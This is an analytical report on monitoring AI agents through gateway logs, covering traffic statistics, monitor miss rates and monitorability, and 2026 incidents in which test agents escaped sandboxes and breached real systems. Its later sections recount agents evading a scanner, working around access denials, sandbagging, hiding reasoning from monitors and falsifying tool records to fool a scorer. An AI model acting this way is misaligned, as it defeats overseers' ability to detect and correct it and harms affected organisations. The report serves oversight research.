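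A count of tool-call requests can include ones that no harness could have carried out, because a request is only text and may name a tool that doesn't exist or contain arguments that the harness can't read. For example, Clark sent 213 tool calls to an open-weight model hosted by one provider and got errors that disappeared when he switched to another provider with the same model and code.

Clark's percentages are shares of requests, whereas Aubakirova and colleagues mostly report shares of tokens. The two can differ widely. If a gateway relays one 20,000-token coding request that ends in a tool call and 40 chat requests of 500 tokens each that don't, the coding request accounts for half the tokens but only one of the 41 requests. Token shares therefore can't establish Aubakirova and colleagues' conclusion that the median request is now part of an "agent-like loop". Clark's 55% is better support,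 though it covers only one family of models and comes from a later date.

A shorter account of the study, a16z's *State of AI*, makes the stronger claim that the model "iterates until the task is complete". The metadata cannot establish completion, because an agent can leave the same sequence of stop reasons whether it repairs a program on its thirtieth attempt or gives up after that attempt fails.

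### Agents' tokens and people's tokens

The 2025 percentages are also getting old. OpenRouter expected to handle about 28 trillion tokens a week by the time of Clark's talk. At that rate, it would take less than four weeks to process as many tokens as the whole study covered. According to SaaStr, OpenRouter's traffic was still only about 1% of the world's model use.

PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* reports that agents used nearly five times as many tokens as people in OpenRouter's August 2026 data, and that agent use had grown about fourteenfold since February. *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026) gives about the same ratio, but it also uses OpenRouter data.

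To calculate such a ratio, someone has to decide which requests came from agents. OCaml's *Module Generation.Stats*, the documentation of a library for OpenRouter, lists some of what OpenRouter records about a request, including the calling program's user-agent, an optional session identifier and the stop reason. These are clues about the program that sent the request. But if a developer types one question into Claude Code and reads the answer, it isn't obvious whether to count her tokens as an agent's or a person's, and any rule for sorting them will be somewhat arbitrary.

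Tokens also exaggerate how much more agents do than people, because a harness resends the same text so often. If the first request in a session has *b* tokens and each later one adds *d* tokens, then *n* model calls send this many input tokens in total:

*nb* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

If an agent makes 20 requests, starting at 5,000 tokens and growing by 1,000 each time, the gateway counts 290,000 input tokens in total. The last request contains the entire history and is only 24,000 tokens long, so the gateway has counted each of those tokens about 12 times on average.

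The University of Washington's *SyFI TraceLab* is a public collection of Claude Code and Codex sessions from 52 users. Its 8,058 sessions contain 114.2 billion input tokens, about 23 times the 5.01 billion that were new text.

PPC Land reports that over 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter came from cached prompts, text that the provider had already processed. If people use 1 unit of tokens and agents use 5, then less than 0.75 of the agents' 5 units is uncached. The uncached amount for people could be higher or lower than that, depending on how much of their text was cached too. The fivefold ratio is useful for planning server capacity, since cached tokens still take some computing, but it is a poor guide to how much more work agents do.

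Counting requests instead of tokens avoids this problem but creates another, because one agent session can make many requests. OpenRouter notes that CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, measured the adoption of AI models by request counts and cited 97.5 million requests within four weeks. Those could be 97.5 million separate questions, or fewer than 1.2 million agent sessions at the average of about 83 model calls per session in the University of Washington's collection.

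### A million tool calls rated by Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses much richer data, a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. The calls came from the company's public API, the service through which customers' own software uses Claude. Claude read each call with its system prompt and the preceding conversation, and estimated how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working and whether a person was involved.

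By Claude's ratings, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

Anthropic's position resembles that of a gateway with a payload log, but it only covers Claude, and one job may use several companies' models. SaaStr's *The real data on AI agents* describes companies that have a leading model make the plan and then send the tool calls to cheaper open-weight models. If Claude made the plan in such a system, Anthropic's sample would include the planning but not the tool calls. A gateway that relayed both models' traffic would have the whole exchange, though only for its own organisation.

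Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. It also can't distinguish real use from deliberate tests of a model, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests. The group of tool calls with the highest average risk score, 6.0 out of 10, consisted of attempts to build backdoors that steal API keys. If these were tests, they are little evidence of what agents do to real companies.

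Other errors can make agents look less dangerous than they are. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out any group with too few tool calls or customers, so the study can't list a harmful use that only a few customers have discovered. Staff checked Claude's ratings against internal data where they could, but privacy rules prevented them from reading the underlying data, so no one could look up a doubtful case and correct it.

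### The 73% and the 0.8%

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement, including the 73%, as upper bounds. When staff checked Claude's ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. For example, a conversation can include a message written by a person because an agent is moderating it, even though that person isn't supervising anything. If one in ten of the "human involved" ratings were wrong, the true share would be about 66%.

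At least about 27% of tool calls therefore had no human involvement visible in model traffic. Some of these calls may still have been checked by a person. For example, a customer may have an employee check every payment after Claude orders it and before the bank receives it, and Anthropic would have no record of this. The 73% figure is an upper bound only on human involvement that leaves traces in model traffic, and total human involvement could be higher or lower.

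The 0.8% figure has even less support. To rate an action as reversible, Claude has to guess at facts outside the conversation. Deleting a folder, for example, can be reversed only if the company has a recent backup. A request to run a script may look harmless even if the script emails every customer. Conversely, a payment that looks irreversible may be part of a simulation in which no money moves. These errors may partly cancel out, but we can't tell from the traffic. Even if the figure is exactly right, it still represents about 8,000 tool calls in the sample.

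### Sampling by call

Anthropic also warns that sampling individual tool calls overrepresents agents that make a lot of them. The effect can be large.

Suppose one agent makes 200 tool calls to rebuild a program, while 50 other agents make two tool calls each to book a meeting room. Each tool call needs one model call. As in the earlier example, each agent's prompt starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each call.

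| What we count | The long-running agent | The 50 short-running agents | The long-running agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Tool calls | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Input tokens | 20.9 million | 0.55 million | 97% |

Suppose a person approves everything the room-booking agents do, but nobody supervises the long-running agent. A study that sampled tool calls would find a person involved in 33% of them, while a study that sampled agents would find a person involved with 98% of them. If only the long-running agent were supervised, the figures would be 67% and 2%. Both studies would be correct in each case, because one measures the share of tool calls that involve a person and the other measures the share of agents that do.

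A larger sample doesn't help. Anthropic's breakdown by industry has a margin of error below half a percentage point because the sample is so large, but this margin covers only random sampling error. Even if we sampled all 300 calls in the example, the long-running agent would still account for 67% of them.

Weighting each call by one divided by the number of calls its agent made corrects this. Each of the 200 calls then counts for 1/200 and each room-booking call for 1/2. The long-running agent's calls add up to 1 and the other agents' calls to 50, so every agent counts equally. But this requires knowing which calls came from the same agent, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link its API requests into sessions.

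The same gap makes it hard to say how many sessions include an irreversible action. Suppose every session had 92 tool calls, the average in the University of Washington's collection, and 0.8% of all calls were irreversible, for an average of 0.74 per session. If no session had more than one, 74% of sessions would include an irreversible call. If the irreversible calls were packed into sessions that contained nothing else, only 0.8% would. Sessions in Anthropic's sample surely vary in length, but the example shows that the same small share of calls is compatible with very different shares of sessions.

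Call-based sampling is still the right method for some purposes, such as estimating how many approval requests a company's staff would face each day. The long-running agent would generate two thirds of those requests.

### Whole sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic makes Claude Code's harness as well as the model, so it could study whole sessions and measure how long turns last, which a sample of isolated tool calls would not have allowed. A turn is the time Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. In interactive use, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat.

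Session data can also change the interpretation of a result. In the API sample, Claude found a person involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Taken alone, this difference suggests that people supervise agents least on complex tasks, where supervision matters most. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%, but experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they tend to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

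Anthropic reports this shift with two caveats. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Part of the shift may also come from the product's design, since Claude Code asks for approval by default.

A gateway could reproduce only part of this work. If it can link the calls in a turn, it could estimate the turn's length from the first request and the last response. But it may not be able to tell whether the user had switched off approvals, because that is a setting in the harness and may not appear in the model traffic. Claude Code's data are limited too, since they cover one product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Even with complete sessions, Anthropic relied on Claude to judge whether its own employees' tasks had succeeded.

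### Counts, bounds and guesses

The numbers in both studies are counts, bounds or guesses, though they look alike on the page. A count is the total number of events recorded in the log. A bound is a limit that the true number can't cross if certain conditions hold. A guess depends on a judgement that nobody can check from the traffic.

| Quantity | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Requests relayed and tokens processed | Count | A complete log |
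| Responses that ended in a tool-call request | Count | The provider's stop reason |
| Tool calls with a visible human involved | Upper bound (73%) | Claude rarely overlooking a person |
| Tool calls from agents with a safeguard | Guess (80%) | Claude's reading of the context |
| Irreversible actions | Guess (0.8%) | What happened outside the traffic |
| Share of tokens spent on programming | Guess (over 50%) | At most 1,000 characters of each sampled prompt |
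| Ratio of agents' tokens to people's | Guess (about five) | A rule for telling agents from people |
| Tasks completed | Not measured | Evidence of the outcome |

The number of responses that ended in a tool call is only a lower bound on the number of tool calls requested, because one response may request several. The University of Washington's sessions, for example, have 743,819 tool calls but only 665,453 model calls.

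An analyst with a complete payload log can count the tool-call requests. This count is an upper bound on the number of requests the harness carried out, as long as it never runs the same request twice. The agent's actions can outnumber the requests, since a single request can start a script that deletes a thousand files.

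## What a monitor reading the traffic can detect, and what silence means

Counts and averages describe traffic as a whole, but an organisation usually also wants to know whether any one agent did something harmful. Cloudflare's gateway handles 20 million requests in a month, too many for people to read, so software called a monitor has to screen them first and pass suspicious cases to people. A monitor may go for weeks without raising an alert. How reassuring that is depends on how many harmful acts leave evidence in the traffic and how many of those the monitor would flag.

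### Rules and second models

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule about the arguments of a tool call. A rule might stop any shell command that contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, or any email to an address outside the company. Rules are fast and predictable and need little compute, but they only match text. In the test-repair session, `rm -rf build/` is inside `run_tests.sh`, so a rule that checks the model's requests would miss it because they contain only the script's name.

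An agent can also get around a rule after the rule has blocked it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked one attempt because it detected a login token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Anyone reading the session would have noticed, but the scanner checked one action at a time.

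The alternative is a second language model that reads the agent's messages and rates them. Its instructions describe what counts as harmful, and it can take the task into account. For example, it can rate deleting `old_invoices/` as more alarming when the developer only asked for a repaired test than when she asked for the deletion. A gateway is a convenient place for this monitor because a request late in the session usually contains most of the session. But if the history has been compressed, the monitor first has to find the earlier calls and link them.

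Reading all the traffic with a second model takes a lot of computing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use.

### Checks before and after the action

A model's response reaches the gateway before it reaches the harness, so a gateway can hold back a tool-call request until a monitor approves it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a comparable check in Claude Code, where auto mode sends each tool call through a classifier instead of asking the user to approve it. Anthropic also scans tool outputs for malicious instructions before the model reads them.

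gu-log (2026), a personal blog, gives Anthropic's test results for the first stage of the classifier and for the full system:

| Test | First stage alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls stopped, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full system stops far fewer harmless calls but lets more harmful ones through. Agent sessions in the University of Washington's collection average 92 tool calls. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% would interrupt practically every session of that length. At 0.4%, about 31% of sessions would still have at least one false alarm. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it amounts to about nine actions out of 52. Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 9% to 30%.

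When harmful calls are rare, most alerts will be false even if the monitor's false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of a million tool calls are harmful, and the monitor catches 83 of them but also stops about 4,000 harmless calls. Only about one alert in 50 would be real, and staff could easily get used to dismissing them.

A monitor can prevent an action only by checking it before it runs, when there is no result to examine. For its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the session as it grows and can pause it and alert the user. The company tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, had it not timed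 out before executing. The low-severity rating fits the command's effect, but a gateway has to work from the request, which was serious.

A blocked agent may also try again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an experiment that started just after a reviewing model had refused an agent's action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The calls that follow a block are therefore worth reading even if the block worked.

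### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its employees use. These agents can reach some of the company's internal systems, including the code for its safeguards. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends. It reads all messages, tool calls and tool outputs, as well as the agent's full reasoning. If something appears to conflict with the user's intent or the company's rules, the monitor assigns it a category and a severity level, and staff review the suspicious cases.

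Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised a moderate-severity alert, many of them from staff testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

In one flagged session, an agent received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around it, including splitting its work into steps that each looked harmless. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the workarounds. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

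The monitor missed less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups. But 0.1% of 20 million sessions would be 20,000, and unusual behaviour may be most likely in unusual set-ups. The figure applies only to internal coding agents. OpenAI disclosed in August that its monitoring had not covered all model runs that used tools. It expanded the coverage after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

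The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, as well as some they had not. How much this proves depends on the number of reports, which IT Brief UK does not give. If there were ten, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. With 100 reports, the chance would be practically zero. Employees also report only what they notice, and those cases are probably the easiest for a monitor to detect.

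OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

An organisation with its own gateway could copy most of this system, but it usually could not give the monitor the full reasoning, because OpenAI returns only a summary and an encrypted block. OpenAI reports that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries did not arrive when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks.

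OpenAI's newer monitor is even harder to copy. Its first stage inspects the model's internal activity at every token, which requires access to the running model. That stage passes possible problems to automated investigators, and the system pages staff for the most serious alerts. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Under these targets, an agent could continue for up to an hour after the monitor first detects a problem.

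### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

The system card compares monitors that read different parts of the same session, so readers can estimate what a gateway loses when it cannot see the reasoning.

| Monitor | What it reads | Who normally has this material |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-only | The inputs and the reasoning | The provider |
| Action-only | The inputs, outputs, tool-call requests and tool results | A gateway with a payload log |
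| Full-context | The inputs, reasoning, tool-call requests and tool results | The provider, or a gateway in front of an open-weight model |

In 2025, Guan and colleagues developed a set of tests in which a model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about it, such as whether a hint influenced the model's answer or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor's score is the share of positive cases it flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheats and clears 90% of the honest runs scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

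Averaged across these tests, monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions. This is unsurprising for a question such as whether a hint influenced an answer, because the answer can look the same either way. The monitors that could read the reasoning also generally did better when the model reasoned longer.

Actions revealed more when the harm was itself an action. In another test, OpenAI told models to sabotage internal services during an ordinary coding task, for example by disabling monitoring. Monitors that could read the actions detected significantly more of this sabotage than monitors that could read only the reasoning. A monitor designed for the test, with access to the whole session, missed almost none. A model has to make a request to disable a service, even if it leaves the plan out of its reasoning. The remaining misses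 depended on how the monitor interpreted the actions. In one, Astra moved a model to a server without monitoring and described the change as a permitted test, and the monitor did not rate this as suspicious enough to flag.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, leaves much less evidence. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose and to hide it. On questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning, and looked specifically for sandbagging, caught under 11% of Astra's attempts and nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It caught none of Astra's attempts on software tasks.

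OpenAI also gave whole sessions to the first layer of its production monitor, which looks for all kinds of misbehaviour. That layer caught 2.1% of the software cases, and still fewer than half when nobody had told Astra to hide anything. An action-only monitor at a gateway would do no better, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as an accidental one in the log.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

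OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with its new model Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It adds that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall.

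The system card also reports a decline in tests without such an instruction. Most of the decline comes from Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omits the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes empty. When Astra reasons for longer, the decline is smaller in most tests.

Telling a model that its reasoning is monitored can change that reasoning. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, and at first a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When a message told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and some successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor that read the full context still caught every successful attack, because the attack commands were in the session.

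AISI's tests may explain why Astra can manage with so little text. Without writing any reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same success rate on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data.

OpenAI reports that Astra is easier for an action-only monitor to read than GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests this is a real improvement, because Astra's answers refer more openly to the hint that influenced them. In a test that involved leaking confidential figures, however, Astra scored better because it hid the figures less skilfully. OpenAI did not find that Astra was less intent on hiding them, so a later model that hides information better could lose this advantage.

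OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that a model can do without written reasoning. When it asked Astra to solve hard mathematics problems secretly during coding work, a full-context monitor always caught the extra reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures even on tasks for which the model needs written reasoning, so this limit may not hold generally. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) suggests that omissions are to be expected because training shapes the reasoning to help produce a good output, while a monitor uses it for a different purpose.

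Some observers have guessed that Astra has a "looped" design, which passes each token through the same layers several times and could let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested this idea on small open models told to conceal what drove their answers. With one model, raising the number of passes from four to eight lowered the reasoning-only score on logic questions from 77.9% to 41.8%. But the scores were fairly stable on five of the eight tasks, and looped models as a group were no harder to monitor than ordinary ones. OpenAI is confident that Astra's greater control over its reasoning does not come from a change in architecture.

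### Fewer flags or fewer harmful acts

A decline in monitorability also makes it harder to compare models by counting alerts. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its employees, with simulated tool results. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI takes the 53% drop as a sign of better behaviour.

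The monitor judged the runs by their reasoning, though, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. Suppose, using invented percentages, that it caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious acts but only 40% of Astra's. The true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and most of the improvement would disappear. Astra also did much better in workplace tests that looked for unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions, with a rate of 3.4% against 18.8%, so at least part of the drop is probably real. We can't tell how large that part is from the number of flags alone.

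### What zero alerts prove

Suppose a company's monitor reads a month of gateway traffic and raises no alerts. How many harmful acts could there have been? For an act to raise an alert, three things have to happen, and each has an invented probability here:

1. The act occurs in a session that the gateway covers (90%).
2. The act leaves evidence in the traffic (70% of those).
3. The monitor flags the evidence (80% of those).

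Multiplying the three gives 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, which is the sensitivity of the whole arrangement, or the share of all harmful acts that lead to an alert. A monitor that detects 80% of the harmful acts it receives evidence of therefore catches only about half of all harmful acts.

We can now calculate an upper limit. Let *λ* be the expected number of harmful acts in such a month. If the acts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate, the probability of no alerts is *e*^(−0.504*λ*). This falls to 5% when 0.504*λ* is about 3.0, so:

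*λ* = 3.0 / 0.504 ≈ 6

The 95% upper limit is therefore about six expected acts. Ignoring sensitivity would give three, the standard limit when a perfect detector finds nothing. The limit means that if six acts were expected, a month without alerts would happen only 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that six acts took place, or that there is a 95% probability of fewer than six.

Silence is good evidence against frequent harm but poor evidence against rare harm. The chance of a month without alerts would be 0.6% if ten harmful acts were expected, but 60% if only one were, so in the second case the company would have learned very little from the silence.

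The Poisson assumption that harmful acts are independent is doubtful for agents, because the same model with the same instructions tends to make the same mistake. If 20 nightly agents all send a customer file to the wrong address, the monitor will probably flag all of them or none. If harmful acts come in batches of ten that the monitor catches or misses together, the limit applies to batches, so a limit of six means up to 60 acts.

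The result is also very sensitive to the second share, the acts that leave evidence in the traffic:

| Harmful acts that leave evidence | Sensitivity | Upper limit with zero alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.72 | 4 |
| 70% | 0.504 | 6 |
| 40% | 0.288 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.144 | 21 |
| 5% | 0.036 | 83 |

The other two shares are easier to estimate. Comparing the monitored traffic with the provider's bill gives some idea of coverage. To measure how often the monitor flags evidence, a company can plant known harmful requests in the traffic and count the alerts, but it has to decide what counts as an alert. OpenAI's production monitor pages the security team only for alerts it rates highest priority, and in the sabotage tests Astra sometimes avoided that rating. A low-priority alert that nobody opens until the following month is closer to a miss than a detection.

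OpenAI's monitor raised no top-severity alerts in five months of real use, covering tens of millions of sessions. If it catches every top-severity act, the upper limit on the expected number of acts in those sessions is three, but if it catches only 1% of them, the limit is 300. Because OpenAI can't confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic, we can't tell from the silence alone which figure is closer.

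Organisations rarely measure what share of harmful acts leave evidence in the gateway's log, because the acts that leave none can't be counted from it. The share also varies with the kind of harm. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the request is in the traffic. If it runs a script that quietly uploads private keys, as in Bühler and colleagues' experiment, there may be nothing for the monitor to flag. For that kind of harm the share is close to zero, so even years without an alert would put no useful upper limit on how often it happens. Estimating the share requires a list of harmful acts from another source, such as the records of the computers where they happened, to check against the gateway's log.

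## What the logs showed in real incidents

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems several times, and investigators could later compare what the agents had done with what the logs contained. An incident can escape notice in three ways:

- **Not recorded:** the act leaves no trace in the log.
- **Recorded but not read:** the log contains the evidence, but no person or monitor examines it.
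- **Read but misjudged:** someone examines the evidence and decides that it is harmless, or less serious than it is.

A fuller log helps only with the first of these. AI companies were testing most of the agents below and kept a trajectory of each run. These trajectories contained roughly what a gateway's payload log would, and usually the model's full reasoning too.

### What Hugging Face could tell from its own records

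In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of security tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way out of the test environment. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

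Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), the company uses a language model to sort through its security data, and a combination of signals revealed the intruder. The company used a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to work out the order of events and which credentials the attacker had touched. It could not tell which model was behind the attack, or even whether that model was commercial or open-weight.

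A gateway at Hugging Face would not have helped. It would have logged the model calls of Hugging Face's own agents, while the attacking agents were calling models inside OpenAI.

The victim's records were also weak evidence of motive. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later, more detailed account by Hugging Face, which covers about 17,600 actions that the company recovered from logs on a code sandbox the agent had used. Hugging Face concluded that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could read the agents' reasoning and thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents had already found a way to work out the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would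 read their trajectories and reject any answer they had got by cheating.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the breach. The agents got software packages from an internal server and had begun using it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

| Date | What staff at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent was using the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | The technical report does not say |
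| June 27 | An alert about network scanning led to ExploitGym agents, which were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package server | They took the server offline and blocked the known weaknesses. Security tests resumed on July 7. |
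| July 17 | Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| July 19 | An alert reported unusual account activity around the package server | They stopped the test and investigated |

The entries for June 27 and July 5 clearly show that people read the evidence but misjudged it. On June 27, responders identified the test, the server and the improvised message board, but still let the run continue. A week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Others therefore had to decide how serious the next alert was without a fact that some employees had already established. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

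The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 came from security and infrastructure monitoring, not from model traffic. The trajectories contained much more direct evidence, since the agents discussed their plans at length. But OpenAI had focused its monitoring of reasoning on its internal coding agents rather than on research runs, and nobody was reading the trajectories. The people who read the infrastructure alerts underestimated them.

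The discovery on July 20 depended partly on luck. The previous day's alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. The two companies made the connection by comparing records nine days after the breach began.

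OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and the June 27 alert did not lead anyone to act, so OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for ruling out a false alarm may matter as much as the monitor.

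Another OpenAI experiment is closer to what a gateway could do. Codex has an optional review mode in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions. OpenAI applied this mode to some of the trajectories afterwards, and in preliminary results it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each trajectory tested. The technical report does not say whether the reviewing model also received the agents' reasoning.

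### What the trajectories held

METR worked from about 1,300 trajectories and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents wrote and read those messages through tool calls, so a payload log of the same traffic would normally have contained them.

To check how complete the trajectories were, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was missing because an agent's container had been reset, which erased the most recent part of the trajectory and the agent's memory of it, though the messages stayed on the board. This is the clearest example in these incidents of activity missing from the main record.

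A gateway might have done better here, because resetting an agent's container should not delete calls that the gateway has already logged. It would also have recorded when each call took place. METR's trajectories gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and some runs lasted days. METR had to estimate the times of individual actions and check its method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. Even a log containing only metadata would have narrowed most of those times considerably.

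The trajectories did not show what caused some other events. At around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all those METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs, but it does not know what. On July 13, when Hugging Face shut the attackers out, one agent noticed that its access had stopped working and guessed that the service was overwhelmed. A reader with only that agent's trajectory could easily have accepted that explanation.

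Some of the attack also ran without model calls. The agents left a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every few seconds, ran them and uploaded the output. A payload log could contain only the commands an agent wrote and any output the agent later read.

The volume of text was also an obstacle. Many of the trajectories were millions of tokens long, and METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 worth of model calls and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another described how an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.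 METR corrected the errors it found and expects there are others. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading, although it found no instance of this.

### False entries in a genuine log

The agents thought the scorer would read their trajectories, so many looked for ways to falsify them. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 trajectories, about 7% of the total. For these calls, the trajectory recorded one command while the agent's environment ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent noted with excitement that the trick had worked.

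Here the agents deliberately made the request differ from its execution, whereas in earlier examples the difference had innocent causes, such as a hook that changed an argument. A gateway's log would have been misleading too, because the request and the false result would have passed through the gateway as they appear in the trajectory.

OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR, which had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, says the agents did alter outputs in the trajectories it reviewed. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed the stored log after the fact. METR found no successful case of that either. But METR's finding matters more to an investigator, because a log that accurately stores a false result still misleads its reader.

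The damage was limited in this case. All the falsified calls that METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise, and the trajectories showed the agents preparing for them. But METR's automated search missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board. A more careful falsification would have been harder to find. According to METR, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never a human investigator.

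### Three breaches in Anthropic's old trajectories

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on July 21, and Anthropic began checking its own security tests on July 23. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic had identified all three incidents by July 24.

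In each case the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. This happened in four separate runs.
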